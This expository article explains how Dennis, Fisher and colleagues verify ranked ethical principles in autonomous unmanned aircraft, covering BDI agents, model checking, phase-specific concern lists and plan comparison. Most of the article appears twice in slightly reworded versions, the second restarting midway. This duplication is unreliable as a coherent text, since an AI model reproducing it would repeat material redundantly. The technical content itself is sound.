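# Ranked ethical principles in emergency decisions by unmanned aircraft

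## Why an aircraft without a pilot needs an order of priorities

An autonomous unmanned aircraft can reach a point where every option breaks a rule or endangers something. One way to prepare for this is to give its software a short list of ethical principles, such as "do not harm people" and "do not damage property", ranked by seriousness, and have it choose the option that violates them least. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster developed this method between 2013 and 2016, starting at the University of Liverpool.

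*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) includes a forced landing among its test cases, which were drawn from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The aircraft's fuel subsystem reports that fuel is low, and the search for a safe landing site fails. The aircraft can reach only a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. In the first field it could bring down the lines, hit other objects on the ground and wreck itself. Landing among the people could kill someone, and landing on the road could damage critical infrastructure. All three landings also break the low-flying rule, which keeps aircraft at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) retells the case with an additional empty field where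 a landing violates nothing. That field makes the choice easy, but without it the aircraft still has to land somewhere, and every available landing breaks a rule.

### What people expect of a pilot

A human pilot in this position has no written instructions on which place to choose. Society trusts the pilot to put lives before the aircraft, before other people's property and, if need be, before the law. The section *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* in the US Code of Federal Regulations allows a pilot to depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

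Applying the Rules of the Air, the legal rules of flight, takes this sort of judgement even in fairly ordinary situations. Two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), imagine that the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Its left is the other pilot's right, so a pilot who obeyed the rule would turn into its path. A sensible pilot turns left. Aviators call this kind of competence airmanship. It includes routine habits, such as checking the fuel before take-off, and, according to Webster, Cameron and colleagues in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), the readiness to break a written rule for the sake of safety.

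Certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft type, assumes good airmanship. The manufacturer of a manned aircraft has to show that the airframe and its systems are safe, but doesn't have to prove anything about the pilot. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) notes that the safety argument assumes the human is benevolent. When software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer needs evidence about those decisions too, because the UK's Civil Aviation Authority expects unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as manned ones.

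Dennis and colleagues see an opportunity in this because engineers can inspect a program, so they can write down an ethical requirement and check that the program meets it. People trust pilots partly because they have no choice, since nobody can predict what a person will do. The 2013 paper's example of a requirement is that an unmanned aircraft should never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option.

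A remote pilot may be available. Webster and colleagues, in the 2014 article, assume that a person on the ground can always take over, and they expect autonomous software to help most when the radio link lags or drops out. The clearest case in which the software's choice determines the outcome is probably an aircraft that is low on fuel and has a broken link.

### An agent that decides and controllers that fly

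The structure of the software determines whether anyone can check such a requirement. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a layered design, called a hybrid architecture, that many autonomous systems share. The top layer is a rational agent, a program that makes discrete choices, such as where to go and whether to divert, for explicit reasons. Below it, conventional control systems such as the autopilot continuously maintain course and height. The bottom layer is the hardware. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the agent does nothing more unless the destination changes or something goes wrong. This separation helps with certification because regulators already know how to assess autopilots and engines, which leaves the agent as the unfamiliar part.

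The layers also leave the agent with a limited number of distinct situations to deal with, where the physics of flight would give it infinitely many. A sensor might detect another aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots. In an example from the 2014 article, the system can reduce this to a single statement that the separation is safe. Low fuel can likewise reach the agent as an alert that is either on or off. The agent's commands are simple too. It issues an instruction to turn to heading zero, and the control system alters course until the heading is zero.

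Programmers write agents of this kind in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and call them BDI agents. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the brakes have failed", and may be false or out of date. A desire, or goal, is something the program has to bring about, and an intention is a goal it is actively pursuing. Webster and colleagues stress that the vocabulary is a metaphor and does not imply human-like thought. They use it because people already explain behaviour this way, so an engineer can see why the program acted as it did.

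A plan connects an agent's beliefs to its actions. It consists of a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a series of steps. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of an agent that has the goal of eating. If it believes that it has money and no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and then adds the belief that it has eaten. An aircraft's plan has the same form. For example, if the aircraft learns of an intruder ahead while it is cruising, it switches to emergency avoidance and requests a route to the right.

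In a typical BDI language, the programmer supplies all of these plans in advance. The unmanned aircraft agent of 2011 had 44. The agent can choose among its plans but cannot create new ones, which is why the forced landing is a problem.

### Checking every possible run

Ordinary testing looks for mistakes by running a program many times, while model checking uses a computer to search every state of a finite model and test whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker returns the sequence of events that led to the failure.

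Webster and colleagues gave a small demonstration in 2011. They wrote the rule about head-on encounters in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The box means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes". The line means that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own direction is to the right. The simulated sensors and navigation system sent alerts at arbitrary times, so the checker had to consider every order in which the alerts could arrive.

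The researchers then deliberately introduced a fault. When a collision alert and a navigation alert arrived together, the correct program responded only to the collision alert, but the faulty version responded to both. It turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to resume its route, since aircraft near an aerodrome normally turn left. The checker reached this combination of alerts and reported the fault, which a programmer testing each alert separately could have missed.

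Their checker was Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, which runs the agent program itself and follows every branch wherever more than one thing could happen next. This is slow because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of branches. When Webster and colleagues wrote a simpler model of the aircraft for a conventional checker called SPIN, checking each property took milliseconds, compared with minutes or hours for the agent program.

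The formula concerns what the agent believes about its direction. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for this choice. Nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. We also judge people in much the same way, by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. The approach separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous action from one that doesn't know the action is dangerous, which seems right for assigning blame. Other methods have to establish whether the beliefs are accurate, because an agent that wrongly believes the road is empty can choose exactly as its designers intended and still kill a cyclist.

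### From rule-following to ethical choice

The 2011 study covered three Rules of the Air: turn right when meeting head-on, turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without clearance. Webster and colleagues wanted rules that might conflict, and the two turning rules do when another aircraft approaches near an aerodrome. They resolved the conflict by hand, putting collision avoidance ahead of navigation, and in the SPIN version they added a matching exception to the left-turn rule. This early work therefore already had an order of priorities, though only for one pair of rules.

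Adding airmanship made the work harder. To let the agent turn left when the oncoming aircraft was turning left, the researchers added new plans. Because the agent no longer always turned right, they also had to replace the property with separate versions for an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all of them. By 2014 the project had twenty-three properties, many based on interviews with aviation experts. This work is useful, but somebody has to foresee each justified departure from the rules before the agent can make it.

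In their 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical by default and comply with the Rules of the Air. When no plan applies, or the agent has tried one and it does not appear to be working, the agent turns to a planner, a separate component that proposes new courses of action. It then has to choose among proposals that nobody has checked in advance. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain that planning and learning are inherently hard to verify, but that a model checker can examine the program the agent uses to choose among the results.

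To do this, they built Ethan, an experimental extension of Gwendolen, the agent language used in the earlier studies. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal article that followed, set out a theoretical framework for ethical plan selection and showed that a model checker can verify that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites the ranked plans as a precedent, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) relies on the same combination of a BDI agent and AJPF.

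### Why the principles can give way

One apparently safer approach is to forbid unethical actions outright, and the philosopher Matteo Turilli has argued for something close to this. People can choose to break an ethical norm and accept the punishment, but punishment doesn't deter a machine, so for a machine the norm has to be a constraint that blocks the action beforehand. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built an "ethical governor" of this kind for autonomous weapons. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, the governor checks any proposed action involving lethal force against the prohibitions and obligations in the law of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes the action if it breaks even one prohibition or leaves one obligation unmet.

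A veto works for a weapon because not firing is nearly always an option. An aircraft short of fuel has no such option. If its only landing sites are a field with power lines, a field with people, and a road, and a governor rules out all three, the aircraft has no permitted action left. It continues to descend, and where it lands is a matter of chance.

Let V(p) be the set of concerns that plan p would violate, where a concern is a concrete outcome that breaches a principle, such as hitting a person on landing. A purely prohibitive governor permits p only when V(p) is empty. In the forced landing, every plan violates some concern, so the governor permits nothing. A ranking compares V(p) with V(q) for each pair of plans. If the comparisons are consistent and cover every pair, any finite, non-empty collection of plans contains at least one that is no worse than the rest. The agent can therefore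 always select a plan, as Dennis and Fisher point out their system must.

Dennis and colleagues treat ethical principles as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when no available choice is more ethical. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this approach with the more common practice of classifying each choice as either ethical or unethical, which doesn't help when all the choices are unethical. Dennis and colleagues keep Arkin's idea that the ethical test comes before the action, but they build the test into the agent, which applies it when selecting a plan.

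Ranked principles are related to what philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply to someone who has already failed in another duty. An example is "Do not land on the road, but if you do, keep clear of the traffic." The second instruction applies only when the aircraft is landing on the road. Ranked principles, however, all apply the whole time, and the agent weighs every plan against all of them.

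Soft constraints let a program break any principle, so it might break one when it shouldn't. Dennis and colleagues limit this risk by having the agent use its ordinary, lawful plans before it asks for others. I think the quality of the proposed plans is a more serious weakness than the permission to break principles would be if those plans were good.

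## Why an aircraft without a pilot needs an order of priorities

An unmanned aircraft flying under its own control can reach a point where every available course breaks a rule or endangers something. One way to prepare for this is to give its software a short list of ethical principles, such as "do not harm people" and "do not damage property", ranked by seriousness, and have the software choose the course that violates them least. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster developed this method between 2013 and 2016, starting at the University of Liverpool.

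One test case in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, is a forced landing. The aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The three places within reach are a field with overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. In the first field, the aircraft could bring down the power lines, hit other objects on the ground and wreck itself. Landing in the second could kill someone, and landing on the road could damage critical infrastructure. All three landings also break the low-flying rule, which keeps aircraft at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures. The paper's cases came from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) added an empty field where a landing violates nothing. If that field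 is within reach, the choice is easy, but otherwise the aircraft has to land somewhere that breaks at least one rule.

### What people expect of a pilot

A human pilot in this position has no written instruction about which place to pick. Society trusts the pilot to put lives before the aircraft, before other people's property and, if need be, before the law. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows a pilot to depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

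Applying the Rules of the Air, the legal rules of flight, takes this sort of judgement even in fairly ordinary situations. One rule tells two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a case in which the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. Because the aircraft face each other, a pilot who obeyed the rule would turn into its path, so a sensible pilot turns left. Aviators call this kind of competence airmanship. It covers routine habits, such as checking the fuel before take-off, but *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) also includes the readiness to break a written rule for the sake of safety.

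Before a regulator certifies a type of manned aircraft, the manufacturer must show that the airframe and its systems are safe, but it doesn't have to prove anything about the pilot, whose airmanship is assumed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) write in *Verifying autonomous systems* that the safety argument assumes the human is benevolent. When software takes over the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer also needs evidence about those decisions, because the UK's Civil Aviation Authority expects unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as manned ones.

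Dennis and colleagues see an opportunity in replacing the pilot with a program. People trust pilots partly because they have no choice, since nobody can work out beforehand what a human being will do. Engineers can inspect a program, so they can write down an ethical requirement and check that the program meets it. One example from the 2013 paper is that an unmanned aircraft should never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option.

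A remote pilot may be available. Webster and colleagues (2014) assume that a person on the ground can always take over, and they expect autonomous software to be especially helpful when the radio link lags or drops out. An aircraft that is low on fuel and has lost its link is probably the clearest case in which the software's own choice determines what the aircraft does.

### An agent that decides and controllers that fly

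Whether anyone can check such a requirement depends on the structure of the software. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a layered design, called a hybrid architecture, that many autonomous systems share. The top layer is a rational agent, a program that makes discrete choices, such as where to go and whether to divert, for explicit reasons. Below it, conventional control systems such as the autopilot continuously hold course and height. The bottom layer is the hardware. Once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there, and the agent has nothing more to do unless the destination changes or something goes wrong. This design helps with certification because regulators already know how to assess autopilots and engines, so the agent is the unfamiliar part.

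The layers also leave the agent with a limited number of distinct situations to deal with, where the physics of flight would give it infinitely many. In an example from the 2014 article, a sensor might detect another aircraft 541.2 feet away on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots, and the system can reduce this to a single statement that the separation is safe. Low fuel can likewise reach the agent as an alert that is either on or off. Commands are simplified too. The agent issues an instruction to turn to heading zero, and the control system alters course until the heading is zero.

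Programmers write agents of this kind in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and call them BDI agents. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the brakes have failed", and may be false or out of date. A desire, or goal, is something the program has to bring about, and an intention is a goal it is actively pursuing. Webster and colleagues stress that these terms are metaphors and do not imply human-like thought. They use them because people already explain behaviour this way, so an engineer can understand why the program acted as it did.

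A plan connects an agent's beliefs to its actions by specifying a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a series of steps. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes that it has money and no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and then adds the belief that it has eaten. An aircraft's plan has the same form. If the aircraft is alerted to an intruder ahead while cruising, it switches to emergency avoidance and requests a route to the right.

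In a typical BDI language, the programmer supplies all of the agent's plans in advance. The 2011 unmanned aircraft agent had 44. The forced landing is a problem because the agent can choose among its plans but cannot create a new one.

### Checking every possible run

Ordinary testing runs a program many times and looks for mistakes. In model checking, a computer searches every state of a finite model to test whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails anywhere, the checker returns the sequence of events that led to the failure.

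Webster and colleagues gave a small demonstration in 2011. They wrote the rule about head-on encounters in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The box means "at every moment from now on" and B means "the agent believes", so the line means that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it also believes its own direction is to the right. The simulated sensors and navigation system sent alerts at arbitrary times, so the checker had to cover every order in which they could arrive.

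The researchers then deliberately introduced a mistake into the program. When the correct version received a collision alert and a navigation alert together, it gave priority to the collision alert. The faulty version responded to both, turning right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to resume its route, since aircraft near an aerodrome normally turn left. The checker reached this combination of alerts and reported the fault. A programmer who tested each alert separately could have missed it.

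Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent program itself and follows every branch wherever more than one thing could happen. This takes a lot of computation because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of branches. When Webster and colleagues wrote a simpler model of the aircraft for a conventional checker called SPIN, each property took milliseconds to check, compared with minutes or hours for the agent program.

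The formula refers to the direction the agent believes it is taking, not the aircraft's actual direction. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this choice on the grounds that nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to, and that people judge one another in much the same way, by whether they made a competent decision with the information they had. The approach separates an agent that knowingly chooses danger from one that enters it unknowingly, which seems right for assigning blame. However, other methods have to establish whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. An agent that believes a road is empty when there is a cyclist on it can choose exactly as its designers intended and still kill someone.

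### From rule-following to ethical choice

The 2011 study covered three Rules of the Air: turn right when meeting head-on, turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without clearance. Webster and colleagues wanted rules that might conflict, and the two turning rules do when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. They resolved the conflict by hand, giving collision avoidance precedence over navigation, and in the SPIN version they wrote a matching exception into the left-turn rule. This early work therefore already had an order of priorities, though only for one pair of rules.

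Adding airmanship was harder. The researchers wrote new plans that let the agent turn left when the oncoming aircraft was turning left. Because the agent no longer always turned right, they also had to replace the property with separate versions for an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all of them. By 2014 the project had twenty-three properties, many drawn from interviews with aviation experts. This work is useful, but someone has to foresee each justified departure from the rules before the agent can make it.

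In 2013, Dennis and colleagues asked what the agent should do when none of its ordinary plans applies, or when one it has tried does not appear to be working. They assume that these plans are ethical by default and comply with the Rules of the Air. When they fail, the agent turns to a planner, a separate component that proposes new courses of action, and has to choose among the proposals. Nobody has checked these in advance, and Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that planning and learning are inherently hard to verify. But the agent's method of choosing among the proposals is a program that a model checker can examine.

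For this purpose the group built Ethan, an experimental extension of Gwendolen, the agent language used in the earlier studies. In a later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out a theoretical framework for ethical plan selection and showed that a model checker can verify that the agent carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites the ranked plans as a precedent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) favours BDI agents because tools such as AJPF can check their decisions.

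### Why the principles can give way

Instead of ranking ethical principles, designers could forbid unethical actions outright, which might seem safer. Matteo Turilli, a writer on computer ethics, has argued for something close to this. People can choose to disregard an ethical norm and accept the punishment, but punishment has no effect on a machine, so the norm has to work as a constraint that blocks the action beforehand. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built such a device, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. According to Dennis and Fisher, the governor intercepts any proposed action that involves lethal force and checks it against the prohibitions and obligations in the law of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any action that would break a single prohibition or leave a single obligation unmet.

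A veto works for a weapon because not firing is nearly always an option. An aircraft short of fuel has no such option. If a governor rules out the road, the field with the power lines and the field with the people, the aircraft has no permitted action left, but it still comes down, and where it lands is left to chance.

Let V(p) be the set of concerns that plan p would violate, where a concern is a concrete outcome that breaches a principle, such as hitting a person on landing. A purely prohibitive governor permits p only when V(p) is empty. In the forced landing, every plan violates at least one concern, so the governor permits nothing. A ranking instead compares V(p) with V(q) for each pair of plans. If the comparisons are consistent and cover every pair, any finite, non-empty collection of plans contains at least one that is no worse than the rest. The agent therefore always has a plan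 it can choose, which matters because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, their system must select a plan in any situation.

Dennis and colleagues treat ethical principles as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when no available choice is more ethical. Like Arkin, they put the ethical test before the action, but in their design the agent itself applies the test when it selects a plan. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts soft constraints with the more common practice of classifying each choice as either ethical or unethical, which doesn't help when every choice is unethical.

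A related idea in philosophy is the contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies to someone who has already violated another duty. For example, in "Do not land on the road, but if you do, keep clear of the traffic", the instruction about traffic applies only once the aircraft is landing on the road. In the ranked scheme, all the principles always apply, and the agent weighs every plan against all of them.

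A fair worry about soft constraints is that a program allowed to break any principle may break one when it shouldn't. Dennis and colleagues limit this risk by having the agent use its ordinary, lawful plans before it asks for others. Their approach gives less protection against a poor planner. If the planner overlooks an empty field nearby, the agent picks the least bad of three bad sites, and the proof that it chose correctly still holds. A governor would have refused all three sites, which might alert a remote pilot but would not land the aircraft.

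Designers could also keep the absolute prohibitions and write an exception for each emergency, as Webster and colleagues did for the head-on encounter, but this covers only the emergencies they foresee. If they rank breaches by gravity instead, they don't need a list of exceptions, because harm to people outranks damage to property whether the trouble began with the fuel, the brakes or another aircraft. They must still set the order beforehand and define what counts as a breach at each stage of the flight.

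## How principles are ranked for each phase of flight

The order that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2013 has four principles: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. Harm to people is the gravest breach and damage to property the lightest. The researchers chose the four as examples to show the method at work, and they assumed that the aircraft flies only in civilian settings. If f₁ to f₄ stand for the principles in the sequence above, the order is

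f₄ ≤ f₃ ≤ f₂ ≤ f₁

where fᵢ ≤ fⱼ means that it is more ethical to violate fᵢ than fⱼ. The policy records only whether a breach occurs, so a dented fence and a demolished warehouse each count as one breach of f₄.

Dennis's slides for a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, use a more everyday ranking, in which killing is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than lying. She describes the method as an implementation of prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind a person unless a weightier duty overrides them.

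### From a principle to a concern

A program cannot act on "do not harm people" until someone has specified which outcomes would harm people in its situation. An aircraft can move ten metres to the left harmlessly in the air, but on the ground it could hit someone. Dennis and colleagues therefore turn each general principle into concerns specific to each flight phase, such as taxiing, take-off or landing.

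They write a ranked concern as E(c, φ, i). Here c is the flight phase, φ is an observable outcome that would breach a principle in that phase, and i is the rank, a whole number starting at 1. A higher number means a graver breach. If φ₁ to φ₄ are the outcomes that breach f₁ to f₄ in phase c, the policy for that phase is

E(c, φ₁, 4), E(c, φ₂, 3), E(c, φ₃, 2), E(c, φ₄, 1)

In the Ethan program, each entry names a phase of flight, and the agent uses the entry only while it believes it is in that phase. If that belief is mistaken, the agent uses the wrong list. For example, an agent that failed to register that it had landed would still treat a ten-metre move to the left as harmless.

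The prototype stores the concerns but not the principles behind them. Because the designers know all the phases in advance, they can translate the principles into concerns by hand and enter the result. This is simpler to program, but the software has no record that a runway light is property or that a collision with a pedestrian harms a person, so it cannot detect a list that departs from the general order.

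### The policy as an ordered set

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher repeated the formal definitions from the group's 2016 article. They write a principle as Eφ, where φ is a statement in propositional logic, and read it as "the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause φ to be false". If φ is "nobody is hurt", the principle covers both hurting someone and letting someone get hurt.

An ethical policy is a pair, Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them that need not be strict. This means that for any two principles, either breaching one is worse under the policy than breaching the other, or both breaches are equally bad.

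The formula Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂, so the agent gives up the "greater" principle more readily. The 2024 version of the general order, f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, looks like the reverse of the 2013 line but has the same meaning.

Every policy also contains a principle, Eφ₀, which is always satisfied and ranks above all the others in this order. It seems to be included so that plans with no violations can be ranked ahead of all others.

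### The lists for three emergencies

The forced landing is one of three scenarios in the 2013 paper. In another, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights stand on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The agent turns left, which risks damaging the aircraft and the lights, rather than turn right and risk damaging the aircraft and hitting the worker, or carry on towards the manned aircraft.

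The remaining scenario starts in cruise, with an intruder approaching head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. Dennis and colleagues suggest that its pilot may be malicious or badly trained. The planner proposes turning left, making an emergency landing, or returning to base.

| Rank | Brake failure at line-up | Erratic intruder | Low fuel |
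|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | Collide with people |
| 4 | Collide with manned aircraft | Collide with aircraft | Damage critical infrastructure |
| 3 | Collide with people | Collide with objects on the ground | Collide with objects on the ground |
| 2 | Collide with airport hardware | Break the turn-right rule; break the 500-foot rule | Break the 500-foot rule |
| 1 | Damage own aircraft | – | Damage own aircraft |

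Ranks can be compared only within a column. Hitting a person has rank 3 at line-up and rank 5 in the low-fuel case, but the lower number doesn't mean it is less serious at line-up, where only a collision with a manned aircraft ranks above it. The size of the gaps between ranks doesn't matter either. The intruder list starts at 2, and renumbering its entries 1, 1, 2 and 3 would change none of the agent's choices, because the rule for comparing plans depends only on which rank is higher and whether two ranks are equal.

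Anyone who reuses the published code should check the order of the ranks. The program for the brake failure reverses the ranks in the table, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft and 1 to hitting the manned aircraft, while the program for the intruder matches the table. If a higher number still meant a worse violation, the reversed ranks would send the aircraft straight into the manned aircraft, since that route violates only the concern with rank 1. The researchers report that the agent turned left, so the reversal is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier numbering.

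The lists also fit the four principles loosely. No list mentions animals, and two include the Rules of the Air, although none of the four principles is about obeying the law. At line-up, "do not harm people" seems to have produced two concerns with different ranks, one for people on foot and one for manned aircraft. This is probably because a collision between aircraft could kill several people, but the researchers don't give a reason. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher themselves raised this split as an unsolved problem. Both concerns are about safety, and the field had no settled account of what should count as a single item, whether items should form a hierarchy (such as safety at the top, with entries below it for whose safety is at stake), or whether each should carry a measure of severity and uncertainty.

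Leaving a concern off a list can do more harm than ranking it badly. The intruder list omits people on the ground, although the planner can propose an emergency landing. The planner records violations using the list that the agent sends it, so if the landing site were a crowded field, the nearest entry would be "objects on the ground", with rank 3. A collision with another aircraft has rank 4, so landing on a crowd would count as the less serious violation.

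### The aircraft or someone else's property

In the general order, damage to the aircraft is graver than damage to property, but the two lists that include damage to the aircraft reverse this. At line-up, the aircraft's own safety ranks below that of the airport's hardware, and in the low-fuel case it ranks below critical infrastructure and objects on the ground. Dennis and colleagues describe a phase's list as a context-dependent refinement of the general order. A refinement would normally add detail without changing the existing order, so every concern that comes from a graver principle should rank above those that come from a lesser one. The two lists are therefore not refinements in this sense.

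The reversal is easy to miss because it doesn't change either result. If the aircraft's own safety ranked above property in both lists, the agent would still turn left with failed brakes, since the other two routes endanger people or a manned aircraft. With low fuel, it would still land on the road. The field with people would remain the worst option, and the field with power lines violates the same two concerns as the road plus two more, so the road is better however the designers rank those four.

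The order matters when one option damages only the aircraft and another damages only property. In the low-fuel case, for example, the agent might have to choose between the road and an empty field so rough that landing there would break the undercarriage. Either landing would breach the 500-foot rule, so the choice depends on what each would damage. The agent lands in the field under the published list, and the operator pays for the repairs, whereas under the general order it lands on the road and the public bears the damage.

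For a third party, the published lists are clearly better. The operator chose to fly, stood to gain from the flight and could insure the aircraft, while the owner of a greenhouse under the flight path did not agree to the flight. If a damaged aircraft may lose control and fall on someone, the planner should label the plan with the risk to people, which already outranks property, so this danger does not justify the general order. Apart from that risk, "do not damage self" mostly protects the aircraft's value to its owner.

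Both rankings give odd results in extreme cases because the policy does not account for the size of a breach. Under the line-up ranking, an agent would wreck itself to spare one runway light, while under the general ranking it would bring down a power line to avoid scratching itself.

Dennis and Fisher repeated the 2013 paper's discrepancy in 2024, again ranking the aircraft's own preservation above property without comment. Their retelling of the forced landing avoids the conflict because it leaves out damage to the aircraft. It counts landing in the field with power lines and landing on the road simply as breaches of "do not damage property", so the four principles alone no longer give the agent a reason to prefer the road. In 2013, the agent had such a reason because landing in the field also risked hitting objects on the ground.

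### Phases that overlap or that nobody foresaw

This approach depends on the agent having exactly one ranked list of principles at a time. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know every flight phase and that the aircraft is never in two at once. In the program for the intruder scenario, the agent keeps the phases separate by deleting its belief that it is cruising when it enters emergency avoidance and restoring that belief when the danger has passed.

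Real emergencies can coincide, and the researchers give an abstract example of what goes wrong. Suppose that two overlapping phases have these lists:

- E(c₁, φ₁, 1) and E(c₁, φ₂, 2)
- E(c₂, φ₁, 1) and E(c₂, φ₃, 2)

Both lists rank a breach of φ₁ as the least serious, but neither list contains both φ₂ and φ₃. φ₂ and φ₃ are each numbered 2 in their own lists, but that doesn't mean breaching them is equally serious. If one plan violates φ₂ and another violates φ₃, the agent cannot determine which plan is more ethical.

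The published lists have the same gap when an aircraft that is already low on fuel and looking for somewhere to land meets an intruder head-on. The avoidance list ranks a collision with an aircraft above a collision with objects on the ground. The low-fuel list ranks a collision with people above damage to infrastructure, which it ranks above objects on the ground. Neither compares hitting the other aircraft with landing among people, which may be the choice the agent faces. These outcomes rank 4 and 5, but on separate lists, so the numbers don't settle which is worse. The line-up list ranks a manned aircraft above people, but it applies only at line-up.

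The merged policy is no longer total, meaning that it cannot compare every pair of plans. Any finite set of plans still contains at least one that no other plan beats, and the agent could pick that one. But it may be unbeaten only because the policy cannot compare it with its rivals, which is a much weaker recommendation than being at least as ethical as all of them. Two lists can also contradict each other by ranking the same two breaches in opposite orders. The researchers say that the plan order would need to be extended to handle both problems.

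Later work by part of the group addresses some of this in a different setting. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart-home agent that can be in several contexts at once. The agent starts from default values, such as 50 for people being safe and −1 for using electricity, and each context changes some of them. At night, for example, being able to see loses its value and being awake gets a small negative value. If there is a fire at night, the agent applies both sets of changes in turn. The researchers require contexts that can hold together to assign the same value to anything they both set, so that the order of the changes doesn't affect the result. They leave open what to do when contexts conflict.

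This requirement would rule out contradictory lists for an aircraft, but it would not fill the gaps. The avoidance and low-fuel lists already agree on the two concerns they share, the 500-foot rule and objects on the ground, but they do not rank aircraft and people against each other. The smart home avoids this problem because all its values are on one scale, so the agent can compare any two outcomes in any context. An aircraft would need something similar, such as a single ranking of every concern, which each phase could adjust.

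Phases that the designers did not foresee are harder to handle. Dennis and colleagues propose that each context should have its own intelligent agent. On entering an unfamiliar context, the aircraft would send this agent its general principles and receive a list of the concrete outcomes that would breach them there. It would not send its ranking of the principles, so its policy would stay private. The aircraft and the agent would need a shared understanding of terms such as "harm" and "property", and the aircraft would have to rely on an unfamiliar agent's list being complete.

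The proposal does not specify where the ranks would come from. The obvious source is the aircraft's general order, which puts the aircraft itself ahead of other people's property. The designers' lists for the brake failure and the low-fuel landing reverse this, but the aircraft would have no such list in an unfamiliar place. If it used the general order there, it would damage someone's property to protect itself.

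## How two bad plans are compared

The planner labels each plan it proposes with the concerns the plan risks violating, and the policy ranks the concerns. The agent then needs a rule for comparing two plans by those ranks. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues wanted to favour plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". These aims can conflict. When the brakes fail, carrying straight on violates one concern, the one about hitting a manned aircraft, while turning left violates two much less serious ones.

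Under their rule, the agent compares the gravest concern that each plan violates and prefers the plan whose gravest concern is less grave. If the two are equally grave, it compares the next gravest, and so on. The number of violations matters only within a rank. For example, if two plans match on all graver concerns, but one violates two concerns of rank 2 and the other violates one, the agent prefers the latter.

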